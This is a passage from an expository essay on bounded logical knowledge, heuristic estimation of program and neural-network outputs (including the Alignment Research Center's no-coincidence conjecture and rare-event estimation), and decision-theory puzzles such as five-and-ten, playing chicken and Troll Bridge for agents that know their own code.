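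- a message m encrypted under key 1
- the key that decrypts it, itself encrypted under key 2

The agent implicitly knows that he has m, since it is inside something he has intercepted. He doesn't explicitly know this, because no rule lets him extract m. Then he intercepts the decryption key for key 2. Applying the decryption rule once gives him the other key, and applying it again gives him m, so he now also knows explicitly that he has m.

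Deduction rules have an advantage over an arbitrary algorithm because each rule translates directly into a law about what the agent knows. For some sets of rules, including the attacker's, an algorithm can also decide in polynomial time whether a deduction exists.

If the logic treats "φ or ψ" as an abbreviation for "not (not φ and not ψ)", the agent can't know one without the other, because they are the same sentence. Pucella recommends giving "or" its own symbol if the modeller wants the agent to be able to miss the equivalence.

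A bigger problem for reading code is that an agent here explicitly knows a fact if a deduction of it exists, however long. An agent given the rule "from the state of the program after t steps, infer its state after t + 1 steps" therefore explicitly knows the output of every run that halts, including one that computes the googolth binary digit of pi. Pucella suggests picking a set of rules that an efficient algorithm can handle, which excludes rules like this one.

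### Easy steps and long chains

An agent that misses some consequences but still draws the obvious ones is hard to model. Artemov and Kuznets argue in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (2014) that most of these models avoid omniscience by making the agent irrational. For instance, an awareness model permits an agent that knows "A and B" but not A. Modellers can fix this by requiring an agent that is aware of a sentence to be aware of its parts, but Artemov and Kuznets think such repairs usually either bring back too much omniscience or leave the agent too irrational.

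Any competent agent can take a single step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A long proof is made up of such steps, so an agent that takes every available step ends up knowing everything that follows from what it already knows. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the task of modelling a limited agent as balancing idealisation against the agent's logical abilities, but this is impossible in a model that doesn't include a count of steps.

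Ho (2001), in *Resource-Bounded Reasoning about Knowledge*, replaces the usual closure law with a weaker one, under which an agent that knows A and "if A then B" can come to know B with some effort but may not know it yet. Ho also introduces a series of knowledge operators indexed by the number of steps. However, the user of the logic has to supply the functions that determine how much effort it takes to reach a particular sentence.

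Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, build the measure of effort into the logic by counting how deeply the agent has to nest arguments by cases. Level 0 contains what is immediately available from the agent's information. A sentence is in level k if it follows by simple rules from other sentences in that level. It is also in level k if, for some basic statement p, it would be in level k − 1 both when the agent assumes p and when it assumes "not p".

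Suppose an agent knows two things about a program and its user:

- The user is the owner or an administrator.
- If the user is the owner or an administrator, the program opens the file.

"The program opens the file" is in level 1 but not in level 0, because at level 1 the agent can consider separately the case where the user is the owner and the case where the user is not. In the first case, the file opens. In the second, the user is an administrator, and the file also opens.

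This shows how the method works and where it is too strict. Most people would draw the conclusion at once, without splitting into cases, so the levels are only a rough measure of what is obvious. Klassen and his co-authors say that their logic still needs to be compared with human performance.

Every sentence in a level follows from the agent's information, and each level includes the ones below it. If the agent's information is finite, every consequence appears at some level. For fixed k, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a sentence is in level k, provided the agent's information is in a suitable format.

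The scheme also covers factoring. We can tell the agent that 8051 is the product of two seven-bit numbers and describe the multiplication as many small facts about individual bits. If those facts are in a suitable form, fixing all 14 bits of the two numbers leaves only simple steps, so the agent finds the factors by level 14. This may require checking up to 16,384 cases. The same approach could require 2^2048 cases for a 2,048-bit product of two 1,024-bit primes, so an agent limited to a modest level would not know the factors.

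Klassen and his co-authors developed their logic partly in response to a complaint about an earlier one by Lakemeyer and Levesque, whose definition they call rather ad hoc. The earlier logic represents basic information as a set of "or" statements, which leads to strange results. If an agent believes at level 0 that either Ann is logged in and the file is open, or Bob is logged in and the printer is on, it must also believe one of those two alternatives outright. The new logic avoids this by letting the agent hold several partial descriptions of the world at once. It does not yet cover agents that reason about their own beliefs, and an agent with contradictory information eventually believes everything.

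*Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) assigns each piece of evidence the amount of resources needed to obtain it, and distinguishes what an agent could observe in principle from what it can observe within its budget. For a reader of code, the evidence could be the result of a test run.

### Testing a theory of knowledge by the length of its proofs

Artemov and Kuznets ask how to tell whether a given theory of knowledge is omniscient in a harmful way. They compare chess with tic-tac-toe. Both games are finite, and the rules of each determine what result a player can force. Many adults know how to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows how to do so in chess. A theory in which an agent either knows something or doesn't has trouble explaining this difference, which arises because chess is a much larger game.

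The test compares the length of a knowledge claim with the length of a proof of what the agent supposedly knows. Let A be any statement of the form "F is known" that is valid in the theory.

- **Weak test:** F has a proof whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of A.
- **Strong test:** an algorithm can construct a proof of F from A in polynomial time.

Ordinary logics of knowledge almost certainly fail both tests. In these logics, "F is known" is F with one extra symbol in front, and it is valid exactly when F is. Such a logic could pass the weak test only if every valid F had a proof of length polynomial in the length of F. The valid formulas include every tautology of propositional logic, and if all of those had short proofs, NP would equal co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short evidence. Passing the strong test would imply P = NP.

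Justification logics pass. They replace "F is known" with t:F, which means "t is a justification for F". If s justifies "if F then G" and t justifies F, then the combined term s·t justifies G. A long chain of reasoning therefore produces a long justification. The agent may still know remote consequences of what it knows, but the claim that it does has to include enough detail to reconstruct the proof. (For the strong test, the claim must also list the axioms that the symbols in t stand for.)

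Similarly, a claim that the agent knows the factoring program prints 83 would have to come with something like a record of the failed divisions by 2 through 82 and the successful division by 83.

The test concerns growth rates, so it can't classify a single fact, such as the factors of 8051 or the outcome of chess on an ordinary board. To explain why nobody knows the outcome of chess, Artemov and Kuznets have to appeal to the actual size of the proof. They also acknowledge that a theory can pass the test without telling an agent how to find a justification. Someone given t can check F quickly, but finding t may be as hard as ever.

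### Choosing between the models

Halpern and Pucella compare what lists, awareness, algorithms and impossible worlds can express. In the simplest setting, the four approaches are equally expressive. For any finite set of sentences, even a contradictory one, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences.

For awareness, the proof relies on an agent that considers no worlds possible. Every sentence is then true in all of the agent's worlds, because there are none in which it could be false, so the awareness set alone determines what the agent knows. If the agent has to consider at least one genuinely possible world, everything it knows must be true together in that world, so it can't know both φ and "not φ". This restriction doesn't apply to lists and algorithms.

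Probability makes a bigger difference, because it has to be assigned to at least one world. In an awareness model, the probabilities still obey the usual laws, so an agent that knows the factoring program's text would have to give "it prints 83" probability 1. Impossible worlds let the agent spread its probability over the ten outputs it hasn't ruled out. The only general constraint on a sentence's probability is then that it lies between 0 and 1. The probabilities of a statement and its negation needn't add up to 1 unless the modeller requires exactly one of the two to be true in each world.

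| What the modeller knows or needs | Suitable model |
|---|---|
| The exact sentences the agent accepts | list |
| The agent lacks a concept | awareness |
| Whether the agent has the answer, but not how it would get it | list or awareness |
| The agent's algorithm and data | algorithmic knowledge |
| The agent's rules of inference | deductive algorithmic knowledge |
| How much case-by-case reasoning the agent can afford | levels of belief |
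| The outputs the agent still considers possible, or its probabilities for them | impossible worlds |

A modeller can also combine algorithms with impossible worlds. Halpern and Pucella show how to turn an algorithm that describes the agent into an impossible-worlds model with a single world, where a sentence is true exactly when the algorithm returns "Yes". For the agent that tries divisors up to 50, neither "the program prints 83" nor its negation would be true in that world. This model reproduces what the agent knows, but it no longer has a separate world for each of the ten outputs, so a modeller who wants the agent to bet on the outputs has to add those worlds back.

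## Estimating behaviour from the code without a proof

An agent that has to put a number on an unknown output can learn from how similar questions turned out. It can also reason about how the parts of the code fit together, without getting as far as a proof. Take this program:

```
1  read three bits x, y, z
2  a = x OR y
3  b = y OR z
4  d = x XOR z
5  print (a AND d) XOR (b AND d)
```

OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1, AND gives 1 if both are, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. If three coin tosses supply the bits, how often does the program print 1?

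An agent can make a first estimate by treating the two inputs of every operation as independent. Then a and b are each 1 with probability 3/4, d is 1 with probability 1/2, and each AND is 1 with probability 3/8. The final XOR is 1 with probability (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%.

But both ANDs use d. If d is 0, both are 0 and the program prints 0. If d is 1, which happens half the time, the program prints a XOR b. If we treat a and b as independent, a XOR b is 1 with probability 2(3/4)(1/4) = 3/8, so the revised estimate is half that, 3/16, or about 19%.

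The values of a and b are also connected. When d is 1, exactly one of x and z is 1, so one of a and b must be 1 and the other equals y. The program then prints 1 only if y is 0, which brings the estimate to 1/4. This is the true value, since the program prints 1 on only two of the eight inputs, 100 and 001.

Trying all eight inputs is easier than estimating when there are only three bits. Nobody could try every input with 300 bits, but the first estimate would still take one short calculation per operation.

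### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, work through a circuit with the same first estimate and the same true value. Write E[X] for the average value of X. The presumption of independence is that, if a reader knows nothing about how X and Y relate, the default guess is

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

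The reader drops the default on noticing a connection. The other steps in such an argument are ordinary deduction.

Mathematicians often reason this way about primes. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N. Known dependencies between the two statements raise this estimate by about 30%. For example, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is odd too. The corrected formula seems to fit the data, though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

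The only pair x and x + 1 that are both prime is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Yet the same argument assigns probability 1 to the claim that there are infinitely many such pairs. The probability from such an argument accounts for chance but not for the risk that the reader has missed something, so the reader has to allow for that risk separately.

### What a heuristic estimator would have to do

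A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical efficient algorithm that takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess. It doesn't look for arguments itself. A proof checker, by contrast, can't confirm a statement without a valid proof. In the example, the quantity is how often the program prints 1, and the argument "both ANDs use d" should move the estimator's guess from 30/64 to 3/16.

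Christiano and colleagues want an estimator with six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Any proof that X is at least 0 has a counterpart among the arguments that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
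- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

Simple rules fail quickly, such as always estimating the midpoint of the proven bounds. If nothing is known about two bits A and B, this rule estimates AB as 1/2, although 1/4 is the sensible default. It also gives 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), so the four estimates add up to 2, even though the products always add up to 1. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and their best attempt for circuits often gives "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

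They deliberately did not require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, though that would be an attractive property. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should move the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chooses which true facts to mention can usually mislead even a good estimator in this way.

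### Errors that nobody can predict

The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* describes an attempt to define the estimator more precisely. (The Center is the AI alignment non-profit where Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper.) The idea is that it should not be possible to tell from the arguments given to an estimator whether its estimate is too high or too low.

Suppose the quantity Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no calculation, the natural estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Someone calculates that the digit for √101 is 5, so the estimate rises to 90.5. The digit for √102 turns out to be 4, which brings it back to 90. Before that second calculation, the best guess about the next estimate should have been 90.5, because any predictable change belongs in the current estimate already. In symbols, if G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given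 the arguments Π, and Π′ is some of those arguments, then

$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

A programmer can cheat to satisfy this condition by giving the estimator a special rule that recognises questions about its own estimates and returns the required answer. The condition also gives little help in designing an estimator, because even its simplest instance includes the estimator's own code.

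The Center therefore tried replacing the outer G with a real average over many problems of the same kind. The errors should average zero and be uncorrelated with the predictors that the arguments supply. Linear regression achieves this, but computing the coefficients may take too long. For the expected product of n correlated normal variables, finding the coefficients that combine two easily computed partial answers can be as hard as 3-SAT.

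Regression has a different problem with the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and column. It can combine three sensible estimates of the permanent into a negative number even when no entry in the matrix is negative. A natural way to combine them avoids this but fails the accuracy condition. The Center gave up on accuracy as the right condition and left the question open.

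### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The first estimate for the three-bit program was wrong for a reason visible in the code. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed more generally that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For instance, if 11% of the decimal digits of pi were 3s, there should be some explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

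The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a precise version for reversible circuits. These are networks of logic gates in which every gate is reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which reads C and an "advice" string π, such that:

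1. for every C that has P, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, with V(C, π) = 1;
2. for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

When n = 10, C has 30 input bits, and 2^20 (1,048,576) of its possible inputs end in ten zeros. If C behaves like a random shuffle of all 30-bit strings, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should do so, and the chance that none does is about e^−1024, or 10^−445.

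Even that chance isn't small enough to rule out luck. The Center suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates each, with a random reversible function of three bits at every gate. At n = 10 there are more than 10^4600 ways just to choose the gates, so some circuits would have P by chance. At n = 20 the chance is about 10^−455,000, and there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of that form, so a circuit of that size with P almost certainly has it for a reason. For example, the circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns final zeros into ones.

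The property P looks odd because simpler ones don't work. The Center first considered circuits that always output 1, but V could test for that without advice by running C on a few random inputs. By contrast, finding an input that breaks P takes about 2^n random tries, which is infeasible for n = 100.

### Why the conjecture asks for less than a proof

The advice has to describe whatever structure makes P plausible. For the circuit that flips every bit, the advice could be that each output bit is the opposite of the matching input bit, which amounts to a proof.

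But suppose C leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. Only 2^n different cases now matter, each with a 2^−n chance of breaking P, so about 37% of such circuits have P. V must accept all of these. For large n it can't check every case, and there is no other structure for the advice to describe. So V will presumably also accept many similar circuits that lack P, which the conjecture allows as long as such mistakes are rare among random circuits.

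If V could never accept a circuit that lacked P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which few complexity theorists believe. This is because any circuit D with n input bits and one output bit can be turned into a reversible circuit that reads three n-bit strings x, y and z, leaves them unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z otherwise. The reversible circuit has P exactly when D never outputs 1. With a perfect V, there would therefore be short, checkable evidence for every D that never outputs 1.

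If the conjecture is true, V would be something like a proof checker for heuristic arguments. The Alignment Research Center suspects that ZFC couldn't prove the conjecture even if it is true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by chance. It also concedes that the advice might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense, so the conjecture could be true for an uninteresting reason.

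Disproving the conjecture would settle one of the biggest questions in mathematics, because it would prove that NP ≠ co-NP and therefore that P ≠ NP. If NP equalled co-NP, every circuit with property P would have a short proof of it, an ordinary proof checker could serve as V, and the conjecture would hold. A disproof would also give the Center a reason to doubt that neural networks have the kind of explanation it is looking for.

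### Pushing 99% towards 100%

The 99% figure matters less than it seems to. We call a circuit a false alarm if it lacks P but V accepts it with some advice. That advice, together with an input that breaks P, is short evidence that the circuit is a false alarm. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is NP-complete. Because of these two facts, there is a fast translation f that turns false alarms into circuits that lack P and all other circuits into circuits that have it.

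A stricter verifier can then require advice for both C and f(C). If C has P, so does f(C), and advice exists for both. If C is a false alarm, f(C) also lacks P, so the stricter verifier rejects C unless f(C) is a false alarm too.

Suppose that f(C) is also a false alarm at most, say, 90% of the time. Each round of this procedure then removes at least a tenth of the remaining false alarms, so enough rounds make them as rare as we like. The assumption could fail, because f might preserve the structure that made V wrongly accept C. The advice and the running time may also grow very fast with the number of rounds. Still, if the assumption is plausible, the conjecture is a stronger claim than it first appears, and perhaps a less likely one.

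### Random neural networks as a baseline

Reversible circuits stand in for neural networks, which pass a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers and applies a fixed "activation function" to each sum. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) asked when a wide network with random weights behaves like a random function, meaning that its outputs on different inputs are nearly independent.

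Their answer, which relies on an approximation for wide networks, is that the activation function must be nonlinear and average zero on normally distributed inputs. The function tanh qualifies. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, qualifies only if shifted down by about 0.4. If k is the correlation between the network's values on two different inputs, each layer replaces k with a weighted average of 1, k, k², k³ and so on. When the activation function averages zero, the term 1 has no weight and the correlation shrinks towards 0. Otherwise, the correlation settles at some positive value.

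Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. Here, P means that no input of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

The claim needs a correction as written. There are 2^n such inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability 2^−n, so on average one input breaks P. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have P, and a verifier that must accept all of them can't reject 99% of random networks. Defining P by only half of the output numbers would fix this, because about 2^(n/2) inputs should then break it.

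Dunbar and Aaronson point out another weakness in their work. They show only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, whereas it is exponentially small for random reversible circuits.

### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs. The expected squared error is then the variance of the output divided by N. The matching sampling principle, from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, is that reasoning from the structure of the network can always do at least as well for the same effort. More precisely, every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation about as long as the list of weights or shorter, such that for any tolerance ε the estimator:

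- takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than 1/ε² runs of the network;
- has a squared error of at most ε² times the variance, averaged over random variants of the question;
- is "mechanistic".

The random variants are there because otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer.

Nobody has defined "mechanistic" exactly. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, suggests as a rule of thumb that an estimator should never assume that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has. Suppose a program reads n bits, the default estimate of its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^n, keeping the default of 0 for the other inputs until it had an explanation that covered them.

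This seems counterintuitive, and it makes sense only if such explanations exist. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while the default estimate is 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The explanation might be that only the first ten bits affect the output, in which case the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

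The potential gain is largest for rare events. If a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10^−18. Someone who knows this structure can estimate that probability from about 3 million samples, whereas observing the disaster even once would take about 10^18.

### Estimating a network's output without running it

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) have carried out part of this programme in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their algorithm reads the weights of a particular multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest standard kind of neural network, and estimates its average output on normally distributed inputs.

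The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximately describes the values at each layer in turn. It uses averages, covariances and, at more detailed settings, higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution. It mostly ignores cumulants above a chosen order. This extends the presumption of independence, since the reader tracks some connections and presumes the rest are absent.

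Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the algorithm reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the network's width. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach the same error. The guarantee applies when ε² is at most about 1/n².

The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 wide. At that width, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at the most detailed setting.

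The results are most impressive for rare events. Wu and colleagues' algorithm estimated how often a value inside a four-layer network exceeds 3, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. With that much arithmetic, sampling does worse than always guessing zero once the true probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% of the true probability even at about 1 in 570,000, a hundred times rarer. It beat every method they compared it with until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695. *Low probability estimation*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, also reports that methods using the model's internals beat naive sampling at such tasks.

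These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code does less well in actual running time, because small overheads take up most of that time. More importantly, the guarantees cover only networks with random weights, which do nothing useful. Wu and colleagues successfully used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Nobody knows whether a similar method can match sampling for very deep or very narrow random networks. The Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve the algorithms for random MLPs.

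### Explanations that may not exist or may be impossible to find

A sceptic can reject Gowers' principle for circuits and networks, because the evidence for it comes mainly from mathematics, where people choose which questions to study. A trained network might work because of millions of small facts with no shorter explanation. The Alignment Research Center reports that other researchers are divided over the basic intuition. The matching sampling principle partly accommodates the objection, because it lets an explanation be as long as the network itself and lets the estimator check patternless details by running them. But the successes so far are on random networks, which have no learned structure to explain.

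The case against being able to find explanations is stronger. Recall the program that prints D if G(x) = y, where G turns a 100-bit seed into 200 bits. A heuristic reader would put the chance that the program ever prints D at only 2^−100, since there are 2^100 seeds and each has a 2^−200 chance of producing y. This estimate is wrong if the programmer made y from a secret seed, and that 100-bit seed is the explanation. But no efficient reader can find the seed if G is a good generator. The no-coincidence conjecture doesn't help, since it requires only that suitable advice exist.

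The Center's answer is to watch the program being made. In a variant of the matching sampling principle, a second algorithm observes the network's training and builds the explanation alongside it, in about the same time as the training. For the program with the secret seed, this would mean watching the programmer choose the seed. This is reasonable for developers who train their own networks, but it doesn't help an agent that receives another agent's finished code.

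Even for developers, estimating behaviour this way is still a plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center admits that the Center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and turning it into advice. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

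## Choosing an action when the agent's own output is unknown to it

An agent can also be uncertain about the output of its own program. More reasoning may not remove this uncertainty, because the agent's conclusions about its action can change the action.

### Holding one's own source code

A program can obtain its own full text by storing part of it and rebuilding the rest. It can't store a complete copy, because the text would then have to be longer than itself. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that for any program F that reads a program text and an input x, there is a program E that does on every x what F does when given E's text and x. A programmer can therefore write a program as if its own text were one of its inputs.

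To build E, let fill(q) be the text of a program that reads x and runs q on the pair (q, x). Then write G:

```
1  read a program text q and an input x
2  work out the text fill(q)
3  run F on fill(q) and x
```

E is the program whose text is fill(G). On input x, E runs G on G's own text and x. Line 2 computes fill(G), which is E's text, and line 3 passes that text to F. If F just prints the text it receives, E is a quine, a program that prints its own text.

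An agent can have its own source code and still not know its output. If it tries to find out what it will do by running its own program on the choice it faces, the copy starts by running another copy, and so on, so no copy ever decides. Proving what it will do might be quicker, and for a program whose whole text is "take the left box" the proof is one line long. But an agent that reasons before it acts may react to what it proves. An extreme case is the earlier program that searches for a proof that it prints 0 and prints 1 if it finds one.

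### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Suppose an agent has two options:

- **Safe** pays 1/2.
- **Bet** pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this very choice, picks Safe. Otherwise it pays 0.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* calls this the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An omniscient optimiser is a deterministic agent that knows each option's payoff and takes the option with the higher one.

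| The program picks | It gets | The other option would have paid |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 1 |
| Bet | 0 | 1/2 |

If the agent picks Safe, Bet is worth 1, and since the agent knows this, it should have picked Bet. If it picks Bet, Bet is worth 0, and it should have picked Safe. So no omniscient optimiser can exist for this problem, however much time it has.

A program can still easily do well by always taking Safe. This gets it 1/2 every time, and no deterministic program gets more. But no program can base that choice on knowing that Safe pays more.

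The offer is artificial, as the paper says, but a game between two agents that reason about each other has the same features, because one player may gain by making the other's prediction wrong.

### The five-and-ten problem

Knowing too much about one's own action can go wrong even when nobody is being adversarial. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the code of its world, which simply pays whatever the agent takes. It decides like this:

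```
1  search for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes 5 it gets x,
   and if the agent takes 10 it gets y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
2  if the search finds one with x greater than y, take 5
3  otherwise take 10
```

The agent takes the 5 if the search runs for long enough, even though taking 5 never gets it more than taking 10. This follows from Löb's theorem, by which a system that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10 it gets 0".

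1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent's search then finds a proof with x greater than y, and the agent takes 5.
2. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take 10. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true.

The proof system can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

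Everything the system has proved is true. "If the agent takes 10 it gets 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10, and "If the agent takes 10 it gets a million" is true for the same reason. The agent needed to know what taking the 10 would bring, and it can't learn that from either statement. Probabilities don't help much either, because an agent that is certain it won't take the 10 has to divide zero by zero to calculate its expected payoff given that it does.

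Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by having the code above take 5 when it finds a proof and 10 by default. A more even-handed agent could look for any proofs about payoffs, shortest first, and take the better action. In this simple world it would take the 10, because the sensible proofs are very short. But if someone rewrites the world's code to do the same thing in a complicated way, the sensible proofs get longer, while the useless ones hardly do, because they don't depend on the complicated part.

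Being unsure about its hardware doesn't help the agent much either. If it is 95% confident that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the bad proof can still succeed under that assumption. The remaining possibilities may also be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always goes left because it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would do badly. If that is its only reason for going left, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

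### Acting against any proof of one's own action

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011), a remedy that he worked out with Vladimir Nesov gives the agent a rule that they call playing chicken with the universe. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a family of proposals in which an agent considers what follows from its own algorithm giving a particular output.) The agent can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that always knows whether a statement is provable in a given system:

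```
1  if the system proves "the agent does not do a" for some action a, do a
2  for each action a, find a payoff u such that the system proves
   "if the agent does a, it gets u"
3  do the action with the highest payoff found
```

In the five-and-ten problem, the system can prove "if the agent takes 10 it gets 10" directly from the world's code. If it also proved "if the agent takes 10 it gets 0", it could conclude that the agent does not take 10. Line 1 would then make the agent take 10, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore proves only the payoff that the world's code gives for each action, and the agent takes the 10.

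Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem. One box always contains $1,000, and a second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the second box or both. Here the predictor runs the agent's program, so the world's code shows that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. By the same argument, the agent takes one box. (Decision theorists disagree about whether that is the rational choice.)

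In one simple model, no other rule is guaranteed to work. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies agents that have a provability oracle. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order, which it knows, and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

Suppose such an agent checks the payoff 0 first for the ten-dollar bill and 5 first for the five. If the system proved that the agent doesn't take the 10, it would also prove that if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0. The agent would then record 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, and take the 5. The system can therefore prove that if it proves the agent doesn't take the 10, the agent doesn't take it. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves that the agent doesn't take the 10, so the agent takes the 5.

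To guarantee the best action whatever the true payoffs are, the agent must check the highest conceivable payoff first. This amounts to playing chicken. Suppose the agent always starts with an imaginary payoff, higher than any action can really bring. If the proof system proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that the action brings the imaginary payoff. The agent would then choose an action recorded as bringing that payoff but not receive it, which can't happen if the system is sound.

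This protection doesn't extend to other programs. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein apply a similar method to a program that always answers "low", in a world where "high" is worth 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. The method looks for an action that provably yields 3. Because the program provably never answers "medium", the method can prove that answering "medium" would yield 3, and it recommends "medium" if it checks that action before "high". The method works properly only for an agent that is itself running it.

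The rule has other drawbacks. The oracle can't be built, and Slepnev notes that an ordinary search needs a length limit that nothing in the problem determines. Benson-Tilsen calls the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that an agent able to edit its code would keep the rule.

### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, an informal article presenting results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem where playing chicken backfires. An agent can cross a bridge, which normally gives it a utility of 10, or stay away, which gives it 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets -10. In the simplest version, a dumb reason means that Peano Arithmetic, the system the agent reasons in, is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest utility it can prove.

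Suppose that Peano Arithmetic proves "crossing has a payoff of −10" and the agent crosses anyway. The agent must then also have proved a better payoff for crossing. Peano Arithmetic therefore proves two different payoffs for an action the agent actually takes, so it is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if "crossing has a payoff of −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, and the agent does not cross.

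One reader replied that this reasoning seems sane. That reply is fair for this version because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, an agent that acts only on proofs cannot show that the bridge is safe.

The agent's refusal to cross is harder to defend in the version with probabilities. The agent crosses if it assigns crossing probability zero, a form of playing chicken, and otherwise maximises its expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. A similar argument makes the agent certain that crossing ends in an explosion. It therefore gives up 10 by staying away, even if the loss from an explosion would be only 0.000001, and it never weighs how likely that loss is.

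Making the agent occasionally cross at random doesn't fix this if the troll counts randomness as a dumb reason to cross. In Demski and Garrabrant's more realistic example of the same difficulty, an agent applying for a job as a security guard may find that one random, unpredictable theft goes well. But an interviewer who can read the agent's source code won't hire it if it is the sort of agent that routinely steals.

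### Learning from promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* avoids these arguments by leaving out the rewards that untaken actions would have given. Its agents face an endless series of choices. In each round t, the agent picks an option, states an estimate e_t of its reward, and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. It tries to do well in the current round and ignores effects on later ones.

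The agent considers a list of hypotheses, for instance all those that a program can compute within some time bound. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A test of a hypothesis is a round in which the agent does what the hypothesis recommends. Its record after T rounds is the total reward from its tests minus the total it promised in them:

$$\text{record}_T = \sum_{\text{tests } t \le T} (r_t - h_t),$$

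where h_t is the promise. An agent is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

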